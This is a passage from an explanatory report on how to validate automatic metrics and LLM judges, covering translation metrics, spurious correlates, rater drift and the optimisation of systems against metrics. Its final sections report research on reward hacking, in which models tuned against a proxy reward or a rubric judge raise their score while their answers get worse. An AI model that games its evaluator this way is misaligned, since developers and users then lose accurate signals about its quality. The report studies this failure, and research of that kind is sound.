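3. For each sentence, the method puts the earlier translations and their marked errors into the judge's prompt as examples.
4. The judge marks the errors in the new translation.

Finkelstein and colleagues tested this on data from WMT, an annual conference that compares translation systems and metrics. They treated each system in turn as the new one and left its ratings out of the prompt. They measured agreement by character-level F1, which is high only if the judge marks most of the characters the rater marked and few others. The judge scored 51.6 on the 2023 test set, 54% higher than the 33.5 scored by XCOMET, a leading trained metric. On the 2024 set, it scored 35.6 to XCOMET's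 16.2, an improvement of 119%.

XCOMET is a weak comparison because it had no ratings from these test sets. A fairer baseline is the same judge with the same pool of examples shuffled between sentences, which scored 34.7 on the 2023 set and 24.5 on the 2024 set. The improvement over this baseline is almost 50% in 2023 and about 45% in 2024, so the advantage is large but much more even across the two sets than in the headline figures.

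Putting labelled test items into a metric's prompt would normally invalidate the test, but it is legitimate here because the method is only meant to work for new systems on the same sentences, rated by the same rater. The held-out system's ratings are unseen, so they can test that claim. In the terms of generalizability theory, items and raters are fixed facets and systems are a random facet.

The judge might still be copying old errors instead of assessing the new translation. To check this, Finkelstein and colleagues built a "Parrot", which marks any piece of text that a rater had marked in an earlier translation of the same sentence. They also removed from the examples any translation identical to the new one and every error that matched a true error in it. The table gives F1 on the 2023 test set for these controls and others.

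| Metric | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist: same sentence, same rater | 45.7 | 57.5 |
| Specialist with matching errors removed | 38.3 | 50.7 |
| Same sentence, different rater | 30.8 | 38.8 |
| Different sentence, same rater | 22.9 | 31.3 |
| Examples shuffled between sentences | 31.5 | 37.8 |
| Parrot | 27.6 | 36.5 |
| XCOMET | 32.7 | 34.3 |
| A second round of human ratings | 34.9 | 38.7 |

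Copying explains part of the result, but the judge still outperformed XCOMET by a wide margin without the errors it could have copied. The gain also appeared when GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judge beat XCOMET even with ratings of only three earlier systems.

The Specialist's advantage over shuffled examples disappeared when the examples came from a different rater. It also agreed with its own rater much more closely than a second round of human ratings did, so it had probably learned that rater's habits as well as the difficulties of each sentence. This is useful for a team that wants consistent scores from one trusted rater, but the F1 of 57.5 does not measure agreement with people in general.

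The method would also fail on new sentences until people had rated several translations of each. It could work poorly on a new system if that system's mistakes are unlike those of earlier systems. In tests on individual systems, the Specialist beat shuffled examples for every Chinese-to-English system and for all but the weakest English-to-German one, though its agreement with raters tended to be lower for the best systems. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, it did not significantly improve on shuffled examples. The shuffled version already agreed with the raters there more closely than they agreed with each other, which left no way to measure further improvement.

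### Correlations over a dozen systems

Developers often want to know which system is better overall, so researchers also correlate each system's average metric score with its average human rating. The sample size is then the number of systems, no matter how many outputs people rated. A standard approximation, Fisher's transformation, converts the correlation r to z = artanh(r), which has a standard error of 1/√(k − 3) for k systems. For an observed Pearson correlation of 0.80, it gives these intervals:

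| Systems | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.42 to 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

With 12 systems, a metric with a correlation of 0.80 could be excellent or mediocre. Collecting more ratings per system makes the averages more precise but doesn't remove this uncertainty. If several of the 12 systems are versions of one model, the uncertainty is probably greater.

Two metrics scored on the same systems share much of their sampling error, so it is better to test the difference between them than to compare their confidence intervals. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared every pair of metrics on around 20 systems per language pair. They used permutation tests, including one that Deutsch and colleagues proposed in 2021. Such a test repeatedly swaps the two metrics' scores at random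 and counts how often a difference as large as the observed one appears.

A single very bad system can also produce a high correlation, as Mathur and colleagues pointed out in 2020. Suppose the metric's scores and the human ratings are unrelated across 11 systems, each with a standard deviation of 1. A twelfth system then scores 6 points below the average of the others on both. The Pearson correlation over all 12 is 0.75, although the metric only distinguishes the twelfth system from the rest. Kendall's tau is about 0.17, because the outlier affects only 11 of the 66 pairs. This is one reason Lavie and colleagues rely on measures of ranking.

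The same thing happens with individual texts. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), a study of translations of the ancient physician Galen, two extreme passages skewed the correlations for most of the metrics. The study also warns that a correlation depends on how widely the translations vary in quality. A metric with a random error of 1 point has a correlation of 0.95 with quality when the standard deviation of quality is 3 points, but only 0.45 when it is half a point. Teams usually have to choose between systems of similar quality, so a correlation measured on translations of widely varying quality is likely to overstate how well the metric will work for them.

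### Translation metrics in new domains

COMET, XCOMET and similar metrics are general language models fine-tuned on human ratings, mostly from past WMT tasks. They won recent WMT comparisons, but the test texts often came from the same domains as the training texts, such as news. Zouhar, Ding and colleagues therefore collected about 25,000 expert ratings of biomedical translations in 11 language pairs for *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024). The table gives Kendall's tau between the metric scores and the human ratings. One version of COMET was trained on marked errors (MQM) and the other on overall scores (DA).

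| Metric | Trained on human ratings | WMT texts | Biomedical texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | No | 0.134 | 0.213 |
| TER | No | 0.140 | 0.100 |
| BERTScore | No | 0.216 | 0.227 |
| COMET-MQM (2021) | Yes | 0.328 | 0.249 |
| COMET-DA (2021) | Yes | 0.309 | 0.284 |
| UniTE | Yes | 0.301 | 0.249 |
| BLEURT | Yes | 0.214 | 0.100 |

The two columns are hard to compare directly because tau also depends on the quality and variety of the translations in each set. Zouhar and colleagues instead measured each metric's lead over the average of BLEU, TER and chrF, three simple metrics that compare words or characters with a reference translation and have no learned parameters. COMET-MQM's lead falls from 0.186 to 0.081.

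This method assumes that the simple metrics work equally well in both domains, but in the new domain BLEU rose by 0.079 and TER fell by 0.040. COMET-MQM's lead drops from 0.194 to 0.036 against BLEU alone, but only from 0.188 to 0.149 against TER alone. COMET-DA's lead over TER even grows slightly. The loss is therefore real for most of the trained metrics, but its size is uncertain, and the evidence comes from a single new domain.

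COMET was weak on biomedical text from the start, and further training on WMT ratings did not make it worse there. Adding 1,000 biomedical ratings raised its tau from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328. Although COMET lost much of its advantage on biomedical text, it was still the best metric there in absolute terms.

By 2025, trained metrics no longer had that lead at WMT. Lavie and colleagues tested metrics on 16 language pairs, many of them new to the task, using deliberately difficult texts that were longer than in earlier years. The table averages the 14 pairs that had reference translations. The system column shows how well a metric reproduces human comparisons between systems, including how certain those comparisons are. The segment column shows how often a metric correctly compares translations of the same passage.

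| Metric | Type | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | Character overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity of meaning, not trained on ratings | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 | Trained on ratings | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| GPT-4.1 | Judge with a fixed prompt | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| MR7.2.1 | Judge with a prompt from MIPROv2 | 0.760 | 0.467 |
| Sentinel-src | Control that ignores the translation | 0.509 | 0.193 |

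GPT-4.1 was the best metric for comparing systems but did worse than chrF on individual passages, so the best choice depends on which of the two a team needs to judge. Of these metrics, MR7.2.1 is the most similar to the optimised judges in earlier sections. It did worse than GPT-4.1 in both columns, but it used a much smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, and there is no result for that model with an unoptimised prompt.

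Lavie and colleagues call the success of the simple metrics surprising and do not fully explain it. The unfamiliar languages and longer passages may have hurt the trained metrics. Developers had also tuned some of the translation systems on metrics like COMET, which partly explains COMET's poor result on systems. The simple metrics also have weaknesses. Some systems translated into Serbian in the Latin script when the task required Cyrillic, and raters gave the results close to zero. chrF detected such disastrous Serbian translations with an F1 of 17%, against 42% for COMET-22, 74% for GPT-4.1 and 86% for a second human rater.

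Metrics were still unreliable on informal language in 2026. In *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026), 29% of the social-media translations in the validation set had a high XCOMET score and a very low human one. XCOMET gave higher scores to translations with more severe errors, apparently because many of those errors came from translating too literally. BERTScore, which is not trained on human ratings, did the same, so training on the wrong domain cannot be the whole cause. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) reports a similar bias towards literal wording in Russian memes, where the scores of three trained metrics had almost no correlation, or a negative one, with a human evaluator's scores.

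Without human ratings, a team can compare two different kinds of metric to find where one may be unreliable. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), XCOMET and a language-model judge disagreed in 21% to 50% of cases on conversations and social-media posts, but in only about 10% on more formal text. Such disagreement suggests where to spend a small budget for human labels, though it does not show which metric is wrong.

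### Cases that change over time

A metric can also come to agree less with human ratings on the task it was built for, because users, policies and products change. Kleinkop and colleagues call this judge drift. They tested PromptOps, a program that re-tunes a judge's prompt as feedback arrives. The test data were conversations between customers and shopping chatbots, which people had rated from 1 to 5. Each test covered 500 conversation turns, and the distribution of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214. PromptOps re-tuned the prompt at turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417.

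The table shows how much optimising the prompt reduced the judge's average error for four of the twelve set-ups on one type of stream. A negative figure means the optimised prompt did worse than the original.

| Method and judge | Before the change | Just after | After the next re-tuning | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rubrics (medium), GPT-5.4-nano | 58.0% | −12.1% | 10.8% | 24.9% |
| GEPA, then example selection, GPT-5.4-nano | 50.6% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
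| New rubrics (large), Gemma 4 | 59.2% | −11.0% | 16.0% | 38.6% |
| Example selection (large), Gemma 4 | 39.7% | 39.5% | 33.8% | 32.1% |

The two rubric methods had the largest advantage before the change and lost all of it afterwards. Across all three types of stream, every set-up lost some of its advantage just after the change. By the end, each was again better than the original prompt, but most did not return to their earlier level. Kleinkop and colleagues say that the losses are consistent with prompts becoming specialised to old feedback, but that their experiments don't establish overfitting as the cause. The prompts may also reflect which scores were common, which helps only while the mix of scores stays the same.

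The timing of re-tuning also made a difference. When the program re-tuned the medium rubric method as soon as the average error over 20 turns reached 0.4, the overall error fell from 0.53 to 0.47, but the program had to optimise more often. These figures are probably better than a real team would get, because the judge received an averaged human rating after every turn, whereas real feedback is often late, rare or contradictory. A window of 20 labels is also noisy, so a real program would sometimes re-tune a judge because of a few unusual conversations.

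### A change of judge model

The language model that runs a judge's prompt is another facet, and it can change even if the team doesn't choose to change it, for example when a provider retires a model. The prompt's corrections for the old model's mistakes might have no effect on the new model, or too strong an effect.

Moving a metric to another model can also improve it, as happened with the prompt that Kochelka and colleagues revised with DeepSeek. Ryan and colleagues ran the whole AutoMetrics method with each model instead of moving one finished metric between them, so its lower agreement on travel plans when run with GPT-4o-mini does not establish how much a move can hurt.

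The best optimiser may also change with the judge model. Kleinkop and colleagues tried 23 configurations with two judge models and looked for those that no other configuration beat on both error and cost. Only two, both rubric methods, met this standard for both models. A team that replaces its judge model may therefore need to repeat the search as well as rerun the old prompt.

A team that has kept its labelled outputs can check a replacement model without new human ratings by running both the old and new models on those outputs. The comparison is fairest on labels from outside the dev set, because results on the dev labels are biased towards the model used in the search.

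## Can a metric agree with fresh human labels and still measure the wrong thing?

Fresh labels can expose chance patterns in the dev set, but not a pattern that also appears in the fresh labels. Suppose a team randomly divides 400 ratings of chatbot answers into a dev set and a test set, and longer answers tend to get higher ratings in both. A metric that only counts words will agree with people about equally well on both sets, so its dev-test gap will be close to zero.

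Such a pattern can come from the raters as well as the outputs. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people who evaluated language-model answers over three rounds tended to treat density and the number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible.

### Content, criterion and construct validity

A metric is valid to the degree that its score reflects the quality its users want to measure. Ryan and colleagues borrow three kinds of validity from educational and psychological testing.

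Content validity is how well a metric covers what it is meant to measure. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet. The rubric checks that the column has the right label, that each total is correct and that the other sheets are unchanged. One attempt uses formulas, and another pastes in the same numbers, which will be wrong as soon as anyone edits the sales figures. Both pass because no criterion checks for formulas. RubricCraft looks for such omissions by comparing attempts at the same task. On a spreadsheet benchmark, its rubrics passed 29.5% of the wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that the same model wrote from the task and workbook alone. Comparing attempts probably explains little of that improvement, because RubricCraft also had access to the reference solution, and revising its rubrics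 after a single attempt left the grading unchanged.

Criterion validity is agreement with a reference standard, usually human labels. Accuracy, kappa and tau all measure it.

Construct validity concerns whether the score reflects the underlying quality or something that merely accompanies it. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two tests for this in 1959. In the convergent test, different methods of measuring the same quality should agree. In the discriminant test, a measure should correlate less with measures of other qualities than with other measures of its own. Here is how an invented helpfulness metric might do:

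| Other measure | Correlation with the metric | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of helpfulness | 0.60 | 1 |
| Whether the reader solved the problem | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Word count | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The correlation of 0.60 with human ratings looks good, and it could hold up on any number of fresh labels. But the metric hardly agrees with the second measure of helpfulness, and it correlates more strongly with word count than with either. A partial correlation estimates how much agreement remains among answers of equal length:

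(0.60 − 0.80 × 0.70) / √((1 − 0.80²)(1 − 0.70²)) = 0.09

Almost all of the metric's agreement with people therefore depends on length. This calculation can underrate a metric. If longer answers are better partly because they contain more, holding length constant also removes some real differences in quality.

### Simple features that matched learned metrics

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, found this problem in metrics trained to detect unfaithful summaries, which contradict or add to the source article. They define a spurious correlate as a feature that correlates with human scores on the usual evaluation data but not on a carefully constructed test set. For instance, if every reply in a dialogue test is either professional writing or ungrammatical nonsense, a grammar checker will appear to measure conversation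 quality very well.

For summaries, the feature was density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article. Copied sentences are usually faithful, but density cannot distinguish a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies just as much. Density correlated with human ratings of 16 summarisation systems about as well as the trained metric DAE did, and better than FactCC, another trained metric. DAE's scores correlated more strongly with density (0.76) than with the human ratings (0.38).

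Comparing those two correlations somewhat overstates the problem, because human ratings are noisy, which limits how well any metric can correlate with them, while a program calculates density exactly. Durmus and colleagues' comparison of whole systems is more convincing. They measured how often each metric ranked a pair of systems in the same order as people did, first for all the systems and then for those that were highly faithful but copied little.

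| Metric | All pairs of systems | Pairs of faithful systems that copied little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Metric trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

The second group mattered more because it contained the best systems of the time. Its systems were also closer in quality, which makes any metric less accurate, but that alone would lower accuracy towards 50%, not below it. The group contains few pairs, so the exact figures are uncertain. The last row shows a metric that Durmus and colleagues trained with a penalty for retaining information about density. It did better in both columns, so high agreement did not require relying on copying.

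The same thing happened on one dialogue dataset. A combination of a reply's length and its perplexity (a measure of how predictable its wording is) agreed with human judgements significantly better than any of the learned metrics did.

### Predicting a judge's verdict from its rubric

Those metrics used small models, and current judges are far better at processing text. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for a different shortcut by trying to predict a judge's verdict without the output it was judging. They used HealthBench, in which clinicians wrote separate criteria for each of about 5,000 medical conversations. Four small language models answered the conversations, and the judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, decided whether each answer met each criterion. Bagaria and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of the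 criteria alone, using 80% of the criteria for training and the rest for testing.

| Model that wrote the answers | Classifier's accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Always guessing the commoner verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 82.6% | 80.1% | 89.4% |
| LLaMA | 84.2% | 81.7% | 88.1% |
| MedGemma | 88.6% | 86.7% | 83.4% |
| MedLLaMA | 90.0% | 88.1% | 78.3% |

The last column gives the baseline accuracy on the larger of two HealthBench sets, and the classifier scored below that baseline for Gemma and LLaMA. Balanced accuracy is more informative because it averages the accuracy on passes and on fails, so always guessing the same verdict gets 50%. The criteria alone predicted the verdict well by that measure. Bagaria and colleagues found a similar pattern on ResearchRubrics, a set of research questions with their own criteria.

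This does not establish that the judge ignored the answers. A criterion that demands an exact dose is hard for a weak model to meet, so a fail can be predictable, just as a teacher can often predict which exam questions most pupils will get wrong. Criteria that led to a fail were longer on average, possibly because they asked for more. Related criteria on both sides of the 80/20 split could also have raised the classifier's accuracy, as duplicated samples did for image-caption metrics.

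To rule out differences in difficulty, Bagaria and colleagues had another model write two answers for the same criterion, one meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it. The judge passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7% of 493 such pairs. It gave both answers the same verdict in 44.4% and failed the first but passed the second in 17.8%. A judge that tossed a coin for each answer would get 25% of pairs right, so this judge's verdicts did depend on the answers, but weakly.

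They also reversed the criteria while keeping the answers fixed. The verdict changed as expected for 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of LLaMA's. These figures are harder to interpret, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its reverse. For example, if a criterion requires recommending ibuprofen and its reverse requires advising against it, an answer that never mentions the drug fails both. For Gemma, the answer failed both versions in 82.4% of the pairs.

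Bagaria and colleagues tested one small judge from 2024, and a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the reversed answers and criteria, so a stronger judge might do much better. The classifier test also applies only to metrics with different criteria for each item, because a rubric that never changes gives the classifier nothing to learn from. For an optimised judge that uses one rubric for everything, the equivalent check is to predict the verdict from the user's question alone, much as WMT includes a control metric that ignores the translation.

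### When more than one label is defensible

A metric can also be based on a careful reading of the output and still measure the wrong thing, because the labels themselves may be wrong or incomplete. Hasanbeig and colleagues had AI agents audit 19 of their rubric revisions, and the agents judged the benchmark's reference solution to be wrong in 11 cases. Agreement also depends on who labels the outputs. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of 20 datasets in which language models agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts, and most closely on verbosity.

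Even careful experts may find two labels reasonable for the same output. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most rating tasks still require raters to pick one label (forced choice) rather than mark every label they consider reasonable (a response set).

The table shows what can go wrong when a team checks a single ambiguous comment for toxicity. The judges' percentages are shares of repeated runs. When forced to choose, human raters who find both labels reasonable pick "not toxic", while judge A picks "toxic".

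| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | "Toxic" under forced choice | "Toxic" in the response set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 20% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Judge A | 20% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Judge B | 20% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

Judge A has exactly the same view of the comment as the human raters, yet forced-choice labels favour judge B. Suppose the team hides any comment that at least half of its raters could reasonably call toxic. It would hide this comment based on the response sets of the human raters or judge A, but leave it up based on judge B's. Fresh forced-choice labels would wrongly favour judge B again. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice data cannot reveal the response sets unless the instructions specify how to handle ambiguous cases, for example by adding a "maybe" option and defining when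 to use it.

In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. An earlier version of the paper, which tested eight models, gives a toxicity task as an example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced-choice agreement, but its decisions to allow or remove content matched people's decisions 30% less well than those of Mistral Small, which had ranked seventh.

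The 31% is an upper figure that depends on an assumption about how human raters respond. The datasets contained only forced-choice human labels, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets. They varied how often a rater who picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, over the range they had measured in language models. For summary fluency, that rate ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across models. When the assumed human rate was below about 0.2 to 0.3, a measure that compared the full distribution of forced-choice labels did nearly as well as one that used response sets. A team may not need to relabel everything, since collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item.

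### Raters who change their standards

Raters may also change their minds about what counts as good while they are labelling. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that builds automatic checks from people's grades. Most of them graded a language model's attempts to list the well-known people and things named in tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any list containing anything other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the lists varied, they wanted to pass lists made up mostly of proper nouns.

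Shankar and colleagues call this change in a rater's standards "criteria drift". One participant resisted it and twice gave an acceptable output a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades. Whether raters drift or resist, some of their labels don't match their final standard. If a team then splits the labels at random, both halves contain the same mixture of early and late standards, so a metric can agree with the test labels while matching a compromise that the rater never held. Splitting the labels by date would be more likely to reveal the change.

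*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that experts and lay users also revised their criteria after reading outputs, and that some themes became less common, perhaps because the examples narrowed people's attention. The paper raises the question of whether these changes are real drift or a reaction to the particular outputs. If they are a reaction, the human standard has itself overfitted to a small sample.

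You can measure changes in raters' standards by showing them the same items again without telling them. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) did this with two annotators who labelled contrastive phrasing in research papers, with "annoying" as one of the labels. They kept 61 and 67 of their 80 original labels. The first annotator changed labels to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which looks like random inconsistency. The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on recent papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days, which looks more like a changed standard. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people who compared the same pair of responses again after a long delay changed their ratings by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale.

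These annotators answered fixed questions, whereas the EvalGen participants were still deciding what to ask, so the two sets of results are compatible. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a study of another scoring tool, participants seldom deleted the criteria the tool had derived from their data. Standards may therefore settle once people have read enough outputs. One EvalGen participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

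### Making outputs worse on purpose

Labels can't fully test a metric if they share its faults, so Ryan and colleagues also tested AutoMetrics by editing the outputs. A language model proposed ways to make outputs worse and applied them. For comparison, a fixed list of harmless edits, such as rephrasing, reordering and replacing words with synonyms, produced versions of equal quality. The two measures, over N outputs, are

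sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ 1[s_worse < s_orig]

stability = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |s_orig − s_same|

Here s_orig, s_worse and s_same are the rescaled scores of the original, the degraded version and the harmless edit, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Sensitivity is the share of degraded outputs that score lower than the original, and stability is high when harmless edits barely change the score. A team needs both measures, because a metric that gives every output the same score has a perfect stability of 1 but a sensitivity of 0. Stability is also misleadingly high for a metric whose scores all fall within a narrow range.

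On three datasets, AutoMetrics gave the degraded version a lower score in 81.0% to 97.8% of cases, compared with 50% for random scores. Ryan and colleagues ran only 30 trials, so a rate of 81.0% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Catching deliberate damage seems to be easier than ranking real outputs. On the travel plans, one of the three datasets, the better of AutoMetrics' two tau values is equivalent to ranking only about 68% of pairs correctly, if there are no ties.

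A metric that only counts words could pass both tests. If the language model makes travel plans worse by deleting details, every degraded plan is shorter and gets a lower score. Synonyms and reordering hardly affect length, so the metric is also stable. To detect this, the team would have to vary length without changing quality, for instance by adding empty sentences or cutting repetition. Such a test can only rule out shortcuts based on features its designers thought to vary.

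Relying on a language model to write the degraded versions creates further blind spots. It will tend to introduce mistakes that language models recognise, such as a missing hotel, and overlook ones that they often miss, such as a visit to a museum on a Monday, when it is closed. Its rewriting may also leave stylistic traces that a judge could penalise instead of the mistake. Unless people check the edits, nobody knows whether they lowered the quality. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that when models evaluate other models, the results can become consistent with each other while diverging from human judgement. Searching for difficult edits gives a harder test than asking for obvious ones. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites research in which an automated search for perturbations found complex cases where even strong judges often did no better than chance.

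### When predicting the labels is enough

Many developers would say that a metric only has to predict people's judgements, however it arrives at them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) takes a similar position by proposing a statistical test of agreement to justify replacing human annotators with a language model. The airline-service agent gives this view some support. Ryan and colleagues built its metric from only 25 tasks and thought such metrics were likely to pick up peculiarities of the data. Yet after an optimiser tuned the agent to that metric, the agent completed 72% of the test tasks, compared with 60% before tuning and 68% when the optimiser used the true task results. However, the metric's labels were also true task results, so the experiment could not show what happens when raters' habits distort the labels.

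A metric only needs to predict the label when the label is the outcome the team cares about. If a company wants to know how often programmers will accept its code suggestions, a metric that predicts acceptance needs no further justification. Prediction is also enough for tracking a system's average rating while its outputs, users and raters stay much the same, or for deciding which conversations a person should read first, because that person will notice a bad pick. The team should still compare the metric with a trivial one. In SummEval, a widely used set of rated summaries, a metric that always gives 5 out of 5 for consistency would match 89% of the human scores.

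The argument fails when the metric's errors are related to the comparison the team wants to make. A metric that relies on length can predict ratings well across a mixed set of chatbots and still rank a concise new model too low. In research, a judge can distort the effect under study, as the DeepSeek judge may have done with the penalty for false facts. The reasons behind a metric's scores also matter when developers use it to decide what to improve. If its report gives most weight to "thoroughness" and the judge scores thoroughness mainly by length, the developers will conclude that users want longer answers.

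## What happens when systems are optimised against the metric?

Once developers tune a system to raise its score, the metric is applied to outputs unlike those in its dev set. Suppose a metric matches human judgement except on one kind of bad answer, which makes up 1% of a chatbot's output and which the metric scores above everything else. A dev set of 50 random answers has a 60% chance of containing no such answer, and a single one would lower the metric's accuracy by only 2 percentage points. If the chatbot then writes 100 answers to each question and returns the one with the highest score, users will get this kind of bad answer 63% of the time, because that is how often the 100 include at least one.

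Even on 5,000 labels of the original kind, the metric would still be 99% accurate. Training a model on the metric's scores, or rewriting the model's prompt to raise them, can have the same effect because both make high-scoring outputs more common.

### The best-of-n curve

Best-of-n sampling generates n outputs and returns the one with the highest score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers measured what happens as n grows. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences, then used the proxies to pick the outputs.

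One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a description of a tornado. The proxy score had risen from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score had fallen from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions follow a smooth curve:

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

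R is the gain in gold score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far selection has shifted the outputs from what the model would normally produce. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β).

Both constants depend on the reward model. The values α = 1 and β = 0.25 are used here for illustration. With n = 1,000, KL is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 and d is 2.43, so R = 2.43 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.43) = 0.95. The table gives other points on the same curve.

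| Candidates, n | KL | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Ten candidates already give 83% of the largest possible gain here. Beyond 147, the proxy score keeps rising while quality falls.

The researchers chose the formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their errors did less damage. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to the extremal Goodhart effect, in which selection moves outputs outside the range the proxy was trained on. The curve does not measure any difference between the gold model's preferences and what people want.

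### What later studies have changed

The 2022 study found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain from M comparisons:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the largest KL the developer allows, and p is the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If p is 1 and K is large, going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 raises the limit by only 37%. The useful amount of optimisation grows just as slowly, because a K far above ln(pM) adds risk without increasing the possible gain.

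They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) fitted the peak gain (R² = 0.992) only slightly better than ln M (0.990), but much better than √M (0.803). The slow growth is well established in this setting, but the exact formula is less certain. The labels again came from a model, and even the smallest set was several times larger than the dev sets teams typically use to build a metric.

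*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites work by Khalaf and colleagues showing that, besides rising and then falling, quality can improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. Harm depends on whether the metric's errors favour outputs that the search can reach. If a metric scores every output exactly 10 points too high, for example, it still ranks them perfectly and selection does no harm.

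Judges that use rubrics can fail in the same way as reward models. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. A judge marked each criterion as met or not, and training rewarded answers that met more criteria. Three stronger models from different companies served as a reference panel.

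Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. During training, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that each judge had just begun to credit and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

Part of the rise could have occurred because real improvements had run out, leaving mostly errors among the new credits. But performance also declined on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. A nine-point difference in agreement on ordinary answers led to very different results in training.

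Using a stronger judge did not fully solve the problem. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model, but judges who saw no rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result for clinical consultations. Without a rubric, one judge preferred the untrained model in about two thirds of pairs and another in nearly all. A judge from the same family as the training judge found a smaller loss, so a team that checks its system with a related model may underestimate the loss.

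Two judges can also differ for harmless reasons, such as one being stricter. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias only shifts a judge's curve by a constant. A gap that widens during training is therefore better evidence of a problem than one that was there from the start.

### Choosing between answers to the same prompt

Even a small amount of selection may achieve little if the metric cannot distinguish between answers to the same question. Suppose a chatbot writes four answers, with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice has an average quality of 0.74, and a perfect choice has 0.90. Recovery is the share of that possible improvement that a judge achieves:

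recovery = (quality chosen − random quality) / (best quality − random quality)

If the judge gives all four answers the same score, the choice is random and recovery is 0%. If it scores the second answer highest, recovery is −27%. The same judge's scores could still correlate well with quality over a whole dataset, because it gives higher scores to answers to easy questions, which tend to be better than answers to hard ones.

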